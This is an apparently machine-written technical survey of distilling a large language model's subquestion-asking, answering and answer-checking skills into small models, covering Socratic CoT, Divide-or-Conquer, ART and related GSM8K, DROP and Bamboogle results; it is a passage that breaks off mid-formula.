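# Training small models to question and check answers using a large model's questions and reasoning

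## What a small model has to learn in order to check a large one

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its size is the number of its parameters, the values adjusted during training. Large models solve harder problems than small ones, but they cost more to run and still make mistakes. A checker is a model that reads a problem and a proposed answer and judges whether the answer is acceptable. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator. In the past few years, researchers have tried to build small checkers by training them on the questions a large model generates about a problem, its answers to those questions, and its judgements. Training a small model, the student, to reproduce the output of a large model, the teacher, is called distillation.

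"Small" and "large" have no fixed meaning here. Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022), in *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, counted models with millions of parameters as small and models with billions as large. Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *The ART of LLM Refinement*, used a model with 7 billion parameters as the small one.

### Three skills and one wrong answer

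In an example from the ART paper, John buys two pairs of shoes for each of his three children, at 60 dollars each. To find the total, a large model counts two pairs as four shoes, multiplies by three children to get twelve, and multiplies twelve by 60 to get 720. The right answer is 360, for six pairs at 60 dollars a pair. Every multiplication in the wrong solution is correct, so a checker that only redid the arithmetic would miss the error.

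A small model first has to learn to ask subquestions, which are smaller questions whose answers one needs in order to solve or check a larger one. In the example, the subquestions are how many pairs of shoes John bought and how much he paid. The second merely repeats the problem, and the wrong solution contains an answer to it. The first exposes the error, because the solution gives the number of shoes but not the number of pairs, and the price is per pair.

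Then someone has to answer the subquestions. Two pairs times three children is six pairs, and six times 60 is 360. The last step is judging, which means comparing the solution with the subquestions and giving a verdict, the final decision to accept or reject it. A checker can judge without answering, for example by noticing that the solution never gives the number of pairs. The small model in ART does roughly this and leaves the answers to the large one.

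The example is slightly ambiguous, because 720 would be right if "each" meant each shoe. That reading is less natural for shoes, but a student model trained on such problems learns the dataset's conventions for interpreting them as well as the arithmetic.

There is some evidence that a model can have one of these skills without the others. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model answers all the sub-problems of a question correctly but still gets the whole question wrong. In the GPT-3 family, this compositionality gap did not shrink as the models grew, because larger models improved faster at single facts than at combining them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms the gap in newer models, including some from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. Both results concern models that solve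 problems, and the gap narrows when a model writes out its reasoning, so they are only suggestive about checkers. Still, a student that can work out how many pairs John bought and what six pairs cost may fail to combine the two into a verdict.

### Learning from the teacher's text

Suppose the teacher has written out the first step of the shoes problem: the question of how many pairs John bought, followed by the solution, six. The simplest way to distil is to show the student this text and train it to predict each token from the ones before. Shridhar and colleagues, in their 2022 study, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as

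$$\mathcal{L}_j(P) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m_j} \log \mathbb{P}\left(x_j^{(k)} \mid x_j^{:(k-1)}, P\right)$$

Here $P$ is the problem and $j$ is the step number, where each step is one subquestion with its solution. Step $j$ has $m_j$ tokens. The teacher's $k$-th token in that step is $x_j^{(k)}$, and the tokens before it in the step are $x_j^{:(k-1)}$. $\mathbb{P}(\cdot \mid \cdot)$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token, given the problem and those earlier tokens. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the loss positive. A token assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one assigned 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total loss over all steps of all problems.

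The same formula works for all three skills, since subquestions, solutions and verdicts are all text. Summing over the tokens of the subquestions trains a student to ask, and summing over the tokens of the solutions trains it to answer. To train it to check, the sum runs over the tokens of the verdict, which may be a single word, so the sum may have very few terms.

The loss measures the student's agreement with the teacher, and the teacher can be wrong. If the teacher had accepted 720 when the correct answer was 360, the student would lower its loss by accepting 720 too. For problems without worked steps, Shridhar and colleagues had the teacher write the reasoning, compared its last line with the known answer, discarded the reasoning if they differed, and tried again up to three times. This filter rejects 720, but it keeps a solution that mistakes John's six pairs of shoes for six single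 shoes at 60 dollars each, because that also comes to 360.

In the older form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities instead. After the words "How many", the teacher might give "pairs" a probability of 0.7 and "shoes" 0.2 (the numbers are invented). The written text keeps only the word that the teacher picked. To pass on all the probabilities, trainers replace each term of the sum above with $-\sum_v p_T(v) \log p_S(v)$, where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities of teacher and student. The student gets more information from every token, but its trainers need access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies have if they own the teacher. In the final stage of training for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, an open model of 2026, the model wrote its own outputs while several specialised teachers guided it token by token.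 Training on text alone doesn't require this access. Anyone who can buy answers from a large model can collect the text, and the teacher can also be a person or an algorithm.

### What happens to the verdict

A checker makes a false pass if it accepts the wrong answer, 720, and raises a false alarm if it rejects the right answer, 360. How much harm each error does depends on what the checker is used for, and checkers have four main uses.

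A checker can decide when the large model should revise its answer, a step that papers call refinement. A false pass leaves the wrong answer, 720, uncorrected. A false alarm makes the large model run again, and it may replace the correct answer, 360, with a wrong one.

A checker can also choose among several answers. Suppose the generator attempts the shoes problem ten times and gets 720 in six attempts and 360 in four. A majority vote returns 720, but a checker that scores every attempt returns the correct answer, 360, as long as one of the four right attempts outscores all six wrong ones. Only the order of the scores matters. However, more attempts also create more chances for a wrong one to score highly. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found that accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to about 400 and then began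 to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that happen to get high scores from the checker.

When the verdicts filter training data or serve as a reward, a false pass does more lasting damage than a false alarm, because the model being trained learns from the error. A false alarm mostly wastes a sample, unless false alarms cluster on one kind of problem, which then drops out of the data. Comparing answers with a key, as Shridhar and colleagues did, is a crude way to produce these verdicts, and a trained checker is for cases where no key is available.

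Checking a claim against a document is somewhat different from the rest. Suppose a receipt lists six pairs of shoes at 60 dollars a pair, and a summary gives the total John spent as 720 dollars. The useful subquestion is still the one about pairs, but the checker now has to answer it from the receipt, not from what it remembers about shoe prices. Shridhar and colleagues note in the ART paper that earlier work on checking by questions dealt with directly stated factual errors, whereas the error may equally lie in a step of reasoning, and a summary of the receipt could contain either kind.

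### Why oversight research cares

Researchers who work on oversight study how people can keep judging the work of AI systems as it grows in volume and difficulty. To train their checker on grade-school mathematics, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems. A person reading one solution a minute would need some six working years to read them all. Cobbe and colleagues could sort the solutions with an answer key, but most real work comes without one, and having the largest available model check every answer means running the most expensive system a second time. A small checker could read everything and pass on only the doubtful cases, provided that it doesn't miss too many errors.

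*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification for training models on tasks "beyond human scale", which a single person can neither perform nor judge. The method alternates decomposition with distillation. A person $H$ takes a question $Q$ and finds a subquestion that would help, which the current model $X$ answers. After a fixed number of these exchanges, $H$ puts together an answer $A$, and $X$ trains on the pair $(Q, A)$ until it can produce such answers without help. In each later round, the improved $X$ answers the subquestions, so $H$ and $X$ together can manage slightly harder questions. Another model learns to imitate $H$, so the person doesn't have to take part every time.

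Christiano and colleagues' experiments used five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. Learning the program's decompositions took tens of thousands of examples, while learning the tasks directly from correct answers took tens of millions. This fits the idea that teaching a model what to ask is easier than teaching it the answer. But they concede that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

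In iterated amplification, the student $X$ learns only the final answers, not the subquestions used to produce them. For a checker, the subquestions are also worth keeping, because a reader can then see which of them the answer failed. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) allows for this in its account of iterated amplification, where systems may also learn to find good subquestions and combine the answers.

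### Early work and its test problems

Researchers trained models to check answers before they trained checkers to ask questions. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model (trained it further) to solve word problems and labelled its sampled solutions right or wrong by the final answer alone. They then trained a second model, called a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Picking the best-scored of 100 solutions helped about as much as making the generator, the model that writes the solutions, 30 times larger. The verifier could be much smaller than the generator and still help a lot, though Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it often relied on coarse heuristics and did not check the work thoroughly. In 2022 researchers got models to ask questions through prompting, which means putting instructions and worked examples in the model's input, with no training.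 In Press and colleagues' self-ask method, the model poses and answers follow-up questions before it answers the main one. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had the model list simpler subproblems and then solve them in order, with each answer added to the next prompt. When the task was to join the last letters of twelve words, this method got 74.0% right, against 31.8% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out steps without listing subproblems first.

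Much of this work uses the same few datasets. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released with their verifiers, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require steps the question doesn't state. For example, the paper that introduced it takes its title from the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and answering it requires knowing when he lived and when laptops appeared. DROP tests reading comprehension with questions about a passage, and many of the questions require counting or arithmetic.

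GSM8K was hard in 2021 but no longer is for large models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) put the leading models at about 95% and noted that some developers had stopped reporting the score. In 2026 Xiaomi reported 99.6% for the base version of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, before any instruction training, compared with 92.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 92.1% for Kimi-K2. These are a developer's own figures, and the top one is hard to interpret because Vendrow and colleagues found errors in about 5% of the GSM8K problems they examined. A model at 99.6% presumably matches the answer key on most of the flawed problems. It may interpret ambiguous wording as the problem writers did, or have been trained on the test problems.

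*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, and it found saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks. This is a problem for work on checkers, because a generator that is almost always right leaves very few wrong answers to catch. Small models still get problems wrong. *TinyGSM* (2023) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on problems and solutions from GPT-3.5. The model scored 68.2% on GSM8K, and 81.5% once a verifier chose among its answers. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) tested three small models and found that their average accuracy fell from 91.2% on problems of one or two steps to 66.7% on those with seven or more.

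## Which skill to distil: asking the questions or answering them

One model can write subquestions while another answers them. Researchers call a model that only writes subquestions a decomposer, and the model that answers them a solver. The small model can take either role, with a large model in the other. Experiments comparing these two arrangements have mainly tested solving problems from scratch, and they don't measure the separate skill of using subquestions to judge an existing answer.

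### Two small models in place of one

In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. In 2022, Shridhar and colleagues divided such problems between two student models, a method they called Socratic CoT after chain-of-thought prompting. The decomposer asks how many bolts of white fiber the robe takes, and then how many bolts it takes in total. The solver answers one, then three. The teacher was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and the students were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

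Both students train with the usual token-by-token loss, the decomposer on the questions and the solver on the solutions. The solver's input at each step is the problem, the questions so far and the earlier solutions. Those earlier solutions come from the training data during training but from the solver itself at test time, so a solver that wrongly calculates two bolts of white fiber will go on to answer four.

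On GSM8K, people had already written the solution steps, and GPT-3 supplied only the questions to go with them. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, solved 14.10% of the test problems after training on the steps without questions. It solved 17.89% when the other student model, the decomposer, asked the questions, and 21.08% when it received GPT-3's questions at test time. Shridhar and colleagues compare their method with a GPT-3 model of 6 billion parameters, which scored 21.00% after training on human-written solutions. GPT-2 Large matches that score only with GPT-3's questions, and it is about three points short with the decomposer's. GPT-3 wrote its questions with the correct solution in view, so they would not be available for an unsolved problem.

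Shridhar and colleagues also tried to remove the decomposer. They trained a solver to write out all the steps up to the current question, hoping it would learn to split up problems silently. Without questions at test time, it scored 8.18%, compared with 17.89% using the student's own questions. Ordinary training on worked steps had already given 14.10%, so the student's questions added 3.8 points to that baseline, much less than the fall to 8.18% suggests.

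On SVAMP, another set of word problems, adding subquestions to GPT-3's plain reasoning in the training data lowered the score of the largest student, GPT-2 Large, from 23.60% to 18.14%. The two smaller models did slightly better with subquestions. The test had only 237 problems, so the difference for GPT-2 Large is about 13 problems.

On GSM8K, the student asked the same number of questions as GPT-3 for only 42% of the problems. This rose to 80% when Shridhar and colleagues also gave the student the equations of the solution. For new problems, they trained a third model to guess the equations. The guesses were often wrong, but they still led to more meaningful questions.

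Socratic CoT uses a student in both roles, so it doesn't settle which role suits a student better. GPT-3 solved 47.1% of the GSM8K problems when it asked and answered its own subquestions, with one worked example in the prompt. A GPT-2 solver given GPT-3's questions solved 21.08%, and using a GPT-2 decomposer to write the questions instead lowered accuracy by only another three points. This suggests that asking may suit a student better, but the prompts and training differ too much to establish it.

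### Replacing one half at a time

In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) directly compared distilling the two skills. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the teacher and Vicuna-13B, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, as the main student. The student either asked the questions or answered them, and the teacher did the other task.

The prompt tells the teacher to break a question into the most relevant and helpful subquestions, three at most, without answering them, or to reply "No decomposition" if the question doesn't need breaking down. On part of DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, the limit of three raised the score from 56.63 to 59.88. DROP scores measure the word overlap between an answer and the reference. The decomposer writes all its questions before the solver starts. When the teacher instead chose each question after seeing the previous answer, as in self-ask,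 it used more than twice as many tokens on GSM8K and scored slightly lower.

One DROP passage describes an American football game, and the question is how many field goals both teams kicked in the first half. GPT-3.5 asks for each team's number and then for the sum. Before training on the teacher's questions, Vicuna asks which teams played, what they scored and who was leading at the end, which doesn't help answer the question. After training, it asks for the two teams' field goals in the first half.

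Like Shridhar and colleagues, Wu and colleagues can use known answers to filter the teacher's output. They have GPT-3.5 answer the subquestions and then the main question, and keep the subquestions only if the final answer is right. This filter also discards some good subquestions, because GPT-3.5 may answer them incorrectly.

The table gives the results without the filter. Bamboogle is a set of 125 handwritten questions, such as "When did the longest bridge in the world open?", that each require combining two facts.

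| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.13 | 55.73 | 54.4 |
| Untrained Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.93 | 47.13 | 48.8 |
| Distilled Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 67.02 | 55.19 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Untrained Vicuna | 28.13 | 21.29 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Distilled Vicuna | 48.98 | 13.37 | 31.2 |

The distilled decomposer does about as well as the teacher when GPT-3.5 answers the questions. It scores 1.9 points higher on GSM8K, which is within the sampling error for about 1,300 test problems. With the filter, its scores rise to 67.78 on GSM8K and 57.97 on DROP. The distilled solver scores 16 points below the teacher on GSM8K and 42 points below it on DROP. Wu and colleagues conclude that asking questions is easier to distil than answering them.

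Asking is easier to learn in the sense that the student ends up closer to its teacher, but on GSM8K the student learned far more about answering. Untrained Vicuna already asked questions almost as useful as the teacher's, and training added 4 points. As a solver it started at 28.13, and training added 21. A better base model leaves even less for training to improve. When Wu and colleagues used Mistral-7B as the student on Bamboogle, its questions before training led to 56.8% right answers, against 54.4% for the teacher's. Imitating the teacher lowered this to 55.2%, while filtered training raised it to 60.0%. These differences amount to two to four of Bamboogle's 125 questions.

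Prompting can also provide part of the gain. On a subset of GSM8K, adding one worked example to the prompt raised untrained Vicuna's score from 57.0 to 61.5. The distilled decomposer scored 66.5 without an example.

On DROP, the distilled solver did worse than the untrained one, even though training on a task normally doesn't make a model worse at it. According to Wu and colleagues, the likely reason is that the training text contained the answers to the subquestions as well as the final answer, so the solver sometimes mixed up which question it was supposed to answer. On the robe problem, one trained solver correctly found 2 bolts of blue and 1 of white. The third subquestion nearly repeated the second, and the solver then changed the white fiber to 2 bolts, got a total of 4, and gave 12 as its final answer.

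They therefore trained other solvers to give only the final answer. On GSM8K this scored only 5.46, presumably because the student could not work through the calculation before answering. On DROP the score rose from 13.37 to 53.17, close to the teacher's 55.73. A solver trained in the same way on the dataset's correct answers scored 72.55 with subquestions and 72.29 without them. So a 13-billion-parameter student can learn to answer DROP questions well, and by answering directly it beat every pipeline that used GPT-3.5 as the solver. Only pipelines with GPT-4 as the solver scored higher, between 77.6 and 81.0 on a subset of DROP. This result, reported in an appendix, counts against the general claim that only the skill of asking questions is worth distilling.

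Wu and colleagues estimate that the student cut the cost of writing the questions from $0.13 to $0.01 on GSM8K and from $0.73 to $0.06 on DROP. Answering them with GPT-3.5 still cost about $0.62 and $0.96, so the total fell by only about 17% and 40%. They estimated the student's cost by scaling GPT-3.5's price by model size, guessing that GPT-3.5 has 175 billion parameters. Untrained Vicuna would have written its questions for $0.02 and $0.07, so almost all of the saving comes from using a small model. Training recovers accuracy that the small model would otherwise lose.

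### Outside the training domain

Wu and colleagues also claim that the decomposer's skill generalises. They trained one decomposer on GSM8K and tested it on DROP, then did the reverse, and both scored only slightly below the teacher. They didn't compare these scores with those of untrained Vicuna, which are harder to beat. In every row of this table, GPT-3.5 answers the questions, and the trained decomposers were trained on the filtered data.

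| Decomposer | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Vicuna | 62.93 | 47.13 |
| Vicuna trained on the other dataset | 63.15 | 51.05 |
| GPT-3.5, the teacher | 65.13 | 55.73 |
| Vicuna trained on the same dataset | 67.78 | 57.97 |

Training on DROP improved the GSM8K score by 0.2 points, compared with 4.9 for training on GSM8K. Training on GSM8K improved the DROP score by 3.9 points out of a possible 10.8. Most of the gain was therefore specific to the training dataset. The decomposer looks as if it transfers well mainly because untrained Vicuna wasn't far behind the teacher.

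The results do support a weaker claim, that a decomposer trained on the wrong domain does no harm. A solver trained on the wrong domain does worse than an untrained one. With the teacher's questions, a solver trained on GSM8K scored 7.98 on DROP, where untrained Vicuna scored 21.29, and one trained on DROP scored 11.30 on GSM8K, where untrained Vicuna scored 28.13. Separate experiments are needed to show whether a trained checker behaves more like the decomposer or the solver in a new domain.

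The decomposer's advantage also depends on the solver. On subsets of both datasets, replacing untrained Vicuna's questions with the distilled model's added 9.5 points on GSM8K and 14.6 on DROP when GPT-3.5 answered, but only 3.0 and 1.6 when GPT-4 did. A strong solver can presumably work around poor subquestions because it also sees the original problem. Today's large models are much stronger than GPT-4, the strongest solver in the study, so I expect good subquestions to make hardly any difference to them on problems this easy.

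Training the student to ask questions also made it worse at answering them. Wu and colleagues gave the same subquestions to untrained Vicuna and to the trained decomposer and had each solve the problems. The untrained model scored 28.35 on GSM8K and the decomposer 5.99. The scores were 26.63 and 7.87 on DROP, and 32.8 and 17.6 on Bamboogle. Shridhar and colleagues had found a milder form of the problem with GPT-2 Large, which scored 13.25% on GSM8K when one student did both jobs and 17.89% when two students shared them. A small checker that has to answer its own questions would have this problem too. One way to avoid it is to train two adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged, and switch between them.

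### Smaller decomposers

Vicuna has 13 billion parameters and could ask fairly good questions before any training. Tarasov and Shridhar (2024), in *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models*, tried much smaller students, the largest being GPT-2 medium with 345 million parameters. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) write three sets of subquestions for each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, 22,419 sets in all. ChatGPT then answered the subquestions, and they counted a set as good if the final answer was right, as it was for 68% of the sets.

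ChatGPT also judged three times whether each subquestion was useful, and it called about 90% of them useful all three times. The final answer was right in 72% of cases when every judgement of a set was positive, and in 62% when at least one was negative. These judgements accounted for about 70% of the dataset's cost of roughly $100, which is a lot for such a weak signal.

Tarasov and Shridhar compared three ways of training. In plain imitation the student learns from all the sets, and in filtered imitation only from the good ones. The third way is offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards recorded in a fixed dataset, without trying out anything new. In their version, the student also estimates how much reward to expect from the text so far and how much to expect after a particular next token. When it writes, it favours tokens for which the second estimate is higher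 than the first.

ChatGPT solved 53.8% of the test problems using questions from GPT-2 medium after plain imitation, 57.6% after filtered imitation and about 54% after reinforcement learning. With its own questions, it solved 68.2%. The two smaller students did worse than GPT-2 medium. The skill of asking questions was therefore not easy to distil into any of these students, at least by these methods.

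The gap was wider with weaker solvers. Mistral 7B scored 29.3% with the best student's questions and 44.6% with ChatGPT's, so the student's questions led to about two thirds of the teacher's score, compared with 84% when ChatGPT answered. This fits the idea that a strong solver makes up for poor questions. Tarasov and Shridhar don't report how the solvers do without subquestions, so the students' questions may have made some of them worse.

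### Does asking take less knowledge?

Wu and colleagues explain their results by how much stored knowledge each skill needs. Splitting up the question of whether Messi or Ronaldo is older requires only understanding the sentence, while answering it requires knowledge of both ages. Storing facts takes parameters, which a small student model has few of, but a general strategy for splitting up questions might fit into such a model after a few demonstrations. They add that this strategy may be hard to discover but easy to teach, like a law of physics that took great effort to find and that students now learn in class.

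Some of the results fit this. DROP supplies a passage containing the facts, and the student could learn to answer its questions once the training text had the right form. Bamboogle supplies no passage, and the solver distilled from the teacher's answers was no better than the untrained one. The Bamboogle result is hard to interpret, though, because Wu and colleagues mention training on Bamboogle but describe only its 125 test questions. Shridhar and colleagues tested StrategyQA, the yes-or-no questions with unstated steps. Training on human-written facts lowered GPT-2 Medium's score by 2 points but raised GPT-2 Large's by 2 and GPT-2 XL's by 6. They attribute the improvement to the larger model's capacity to store facts.

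Missing knowledge doesn't explain the GSM8K result well. The problems need only arithmetic and some everyday knowledge, such as the number of days in a week, yet the distilled solver still scored 16 points below the teacher. It more likely lacked the ability to carry out several steps without a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolates this ability with a test in which the model is given a dictionary of keys and values, told which keys to look up at each turn, and asked to keep a running sum. The model needs neither a plan nor any stored facts, so a wrong sum is an error in execution. Running this test on a solver before and after distillation would help to show whether its mistakes come from missing knowledge or poor execution.

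Large models also have trouble with execution. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, kept to the structure of their declared plan in only 22–45% of runs on three benchmarks. Executors built to enforce that structure raised success from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. None of these models was a distilled student, but the results suggest that execution should not be assumed to be easy once a model has a plan.

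Newer work on search systems partially supports the knowledge explanation. *Experts are all you need* (2025) trained a model to write subquestions from only 1,000 examples, some of them written by GPT-4o, and the model clearly beat Llama 2 7B prompted with a few examples. In *MAO-ARAG*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter planner by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and penalising cost. This is weaker evidence about asking, because the planner only picks from seven modules, such as those that split a question, search or answer. GPT-4o mini does the splitting, and choosing from a short list is presumably much easier to learn than writing the questions.

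*PIKE-RAG* (2025) assumes nearly the opposite, that good subquestions depend on knowing what the documents contain. A question that no document answers is useless to a search system, however logical it is. To collect training data, a large model proposes subquestions, the system looks for similar questions that its documents can answer, and the model picks the most relevant one and continues from there. Training then favours the sequences of questions whose final answers score higher. The paper gives a reason to doubt that asking takes only general strategy, but it leaves the evaluation of this training to future work.

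There are also practical reasons to distil the answering. *TURA* (2025), a search system that calls outside tools, uses small Qwen3 models for subtasks because DeepSeek-V3, the teacher, would be too slow for live use. The students train on the teacher's reasoning and actions but output only the actions when in use. Since the tools supply the facts, the students don't have to store them. Similarly, when a claim is checked against a document, the document supplies the facts, so a small model may be able to both ask and answer the questions.

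None of these newer studies tests the explanation properly, which would require distilling both skills into the same student and comparing the results with and without the relevant facts supplied. On present evidence, stored knowledge explains part of the difference on factual questions. It doesn't explain the difference on GSM8K, where the larger factor is probably that the solver can compensate for weak questions. These pipelines have no later step that could correct a bad answer from the solver.

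### Questions that suit the solver

If the solver matters this much, copying the teacher's questions may be the wrong goal. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small programming tasks. For example, a task might give the input list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] and the desired output [14, 4]. The reference program subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. The decomposer writes a subgoal instead of a subquestion. The subgoal is the list that the next step should produce, and the solver writes the code for that step.

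The correct first subgoal is [7, -1, 2, -2, -1]. A decomposer trained by imitation might write [7, 0, 2, 3, -1], which is right in three places out of five and so has a fairly low loss. But no single operation can produce it, because the two 1s in the input would have to turn into different numbers. The loss measures only closeness to the reference, so it doesn't reflect that the solver's task is impossible.

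Zenkner and colleagues add a reward that comes from the solver:

$$R(O) = -\mathrm{CE}\left(\mathrm{Synth}(I, O),\, p^*\right)$$

Here $I$ is the current input, $O$ is the proposed subgoal, $\mathrm{Synth}$ is the solver and $p^*$ is the reference code for the step. CE, the cross-entropy, is the same sum of negative log-probabilities used as the loss in imitation, so the reward is high when the subgoal makes the solver likely to write the reference code. At each training step, the decomposer produces one subgoal at random and one to which it assigns the highest probability. In an invented example, if the random subgoal has a reward of −0.5 and the most likely one has a reward of −1.2, the difference is 0.7, and training makes the random one more probable. The decomposer also continues to train on the reference subgoals. Without them, it began to produce meaningless subgoals and solved fewer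 than 20% of the test tasks.

On Deepcoder, a set of list-processing tasks, the imitating decomposer matched the reference subgoal in 79.2% of steps, while the decomposer trained with the solver's reward matched it in 31.7%. Yet the solver wrote the right code in 87.2% of steps when given the reward-trained decomposer's subgoals, compared with 73.0% when given the imitating decomposer's, and it solved 73.6% of whole tasks compared with 66.5%. On string tasks where the order of the steps is fixed, the two decomposers did equally well, as Zenkner and colleagues had predicted, because the decomposer has no choice to make there.

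When the solver received the reference subgoals directly, it solved 94.7% of the Deepcoder tasks. The problem is that a student copies these subgoals imperfectly, and imitation doesn't teach it which mistakes would make the solver fail. This is a reason to distrust measures of how closely a student's questions resemble the teacher's. Tarasov and Shridhar chose their imitation models by such a measure, though they found that it correlated with final accuracy.

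Most of these experiments used very small models trained from scratch. The one test with a language model used Llama-3.1-8B with separate adapters for the two roles. Extra imitation training raised the number of solved tasks from 56 to 61 out of 200, and training with the solver's reward raised it to 69. The reward-trained model solved 13 tasks that the imitation-trained model failed, and failed 5 that it solved. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in ten. The subgoals also came from reference programs, not a large model, so the study is only indirect evidence about distillation.

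It does suggest why reinforcement learning helped here and not in Tarasov and Shridhar's study. Their students learned from rewards for questions that ChatGPT had written, whereas Zenkner and colleagues' decomposer learned from rewards based on its own attempts, including its mistakes. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise trains a decomposer using a second model's answers, with a prompt that asks for subquestions and forbids solutions. But this kind of training ties the decomposer to one solver. Zenkner and colleagues note that theirs needs retraining whenever the solver changes, which is a problem for anyone who rents a large model as the solver, since the provider will probably replace it.

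## Training a small model to decide when an answer needs revising

Large models are poor at deciding when to revise their own answers, so in ART (Ask, Refine and Trust), Shridhar and colleagues gave that decision to a small model called the Asker. Unlike a decomposer, which writes its questions before the problem has been attempted, the Asker writes subquestions after a large model has answered, and decides whether the large model should revise its answer. If the large model revises, a second small model, the Truster, chooses between the old answer and the new one.

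### Leaving the decision to the large model

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again, with no outside help. The table gives the percentage of right answers at each stage. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K: first answer | One revision | Two revisions | CommonsenseQA: first answer | One revision | Two revisions |
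|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Accuracy fell every time. Huang and colleagues ran the full test sets only on GPT-3.5 and used 200 questions from each dataset for the other models, so GPT-4's 4-point loss on GSM8K after the first revision amounts to eight questions. The wording of the prompt also matters a lot. When the prompt just told Llama 2 to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score after one revision was 58.0 instead of 43.5. But none of the wordings they tried raised accuracy above its level before revision.

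Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those studies had checked each answer against the answer key and stopped revising once it was right. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, which means it corrected about a third of its wrong answers. The model could often fix an answer that was already known to be wrong.

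Shridhar and colleagues write that self-refinement also made results worse in most of their tests, but their GSM8K figures look closer to neutral. Accuracy rose in seven of twelve comparisons, mostly by less than a point, and the largest change was a loss of 4.4 points.

### How ART trains the Asker and the Truster

The Asker starts as a LLaMA model with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. Shridhar and colleagues first fine-tune it on worked solutions to the 7,473 GSM8K training problems to familiarize it with such problems. LLaMA 70B then writes five answers to each training problem at different randomness settings, about 35,000 in all. The researchers compare each answer with the answer key and label it "Yes" if it is wrong and needs revising, or "No" if it is right. The Asker's training text for each answer is the problem's subquestions followed by this label, so the model learns to write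 the subquestions before it decides.

The subquestions came with the datasets. People wrote the ones for StrategyQA. The ones for GSM8K are most likely those that GPT-3 wrote to match the human solutions, as in Socratic CoT. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that a large model could write subquestions for datasets that have none, but they didn't test this.

All five answers to a problem get the same subquestions, and each answer's label depends only on whether its final number matches the answer key. The teacher therefore supplies the subquestions but not the judgments. The Asker is supposed to check whether an answer deals with every subquestion, but its training data doesn't mark which subquestion a wrong answer fails, so it has to infer this from the pattern of labels.

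In one problem, a loyalty card gives a customer $1 off her next purchase for every $20 spent. She spent $80 last time. This time her purchase comes to $43 before discounts, and she uses her rewards and a coupon worth twice as much. The large model correctly finds $4 in rewards, then subtracts only the $8 coupon and answers $35. When it reviews this answer, it marks the reasoning as correct and gives $35 again. The Asker writes three questions, about the value of the rewards, the value of the coupon and the amount paid, and concludes that the solution doesn't answer all of them. With those questions in its prompt, the large model subtracts both discounts and gets $31.

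The Truster is a LLaMA 13B model that gives each candidate answer a score. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_j,\,y_k}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_j) - r_\theta(x, y_k)\big)\right]$$

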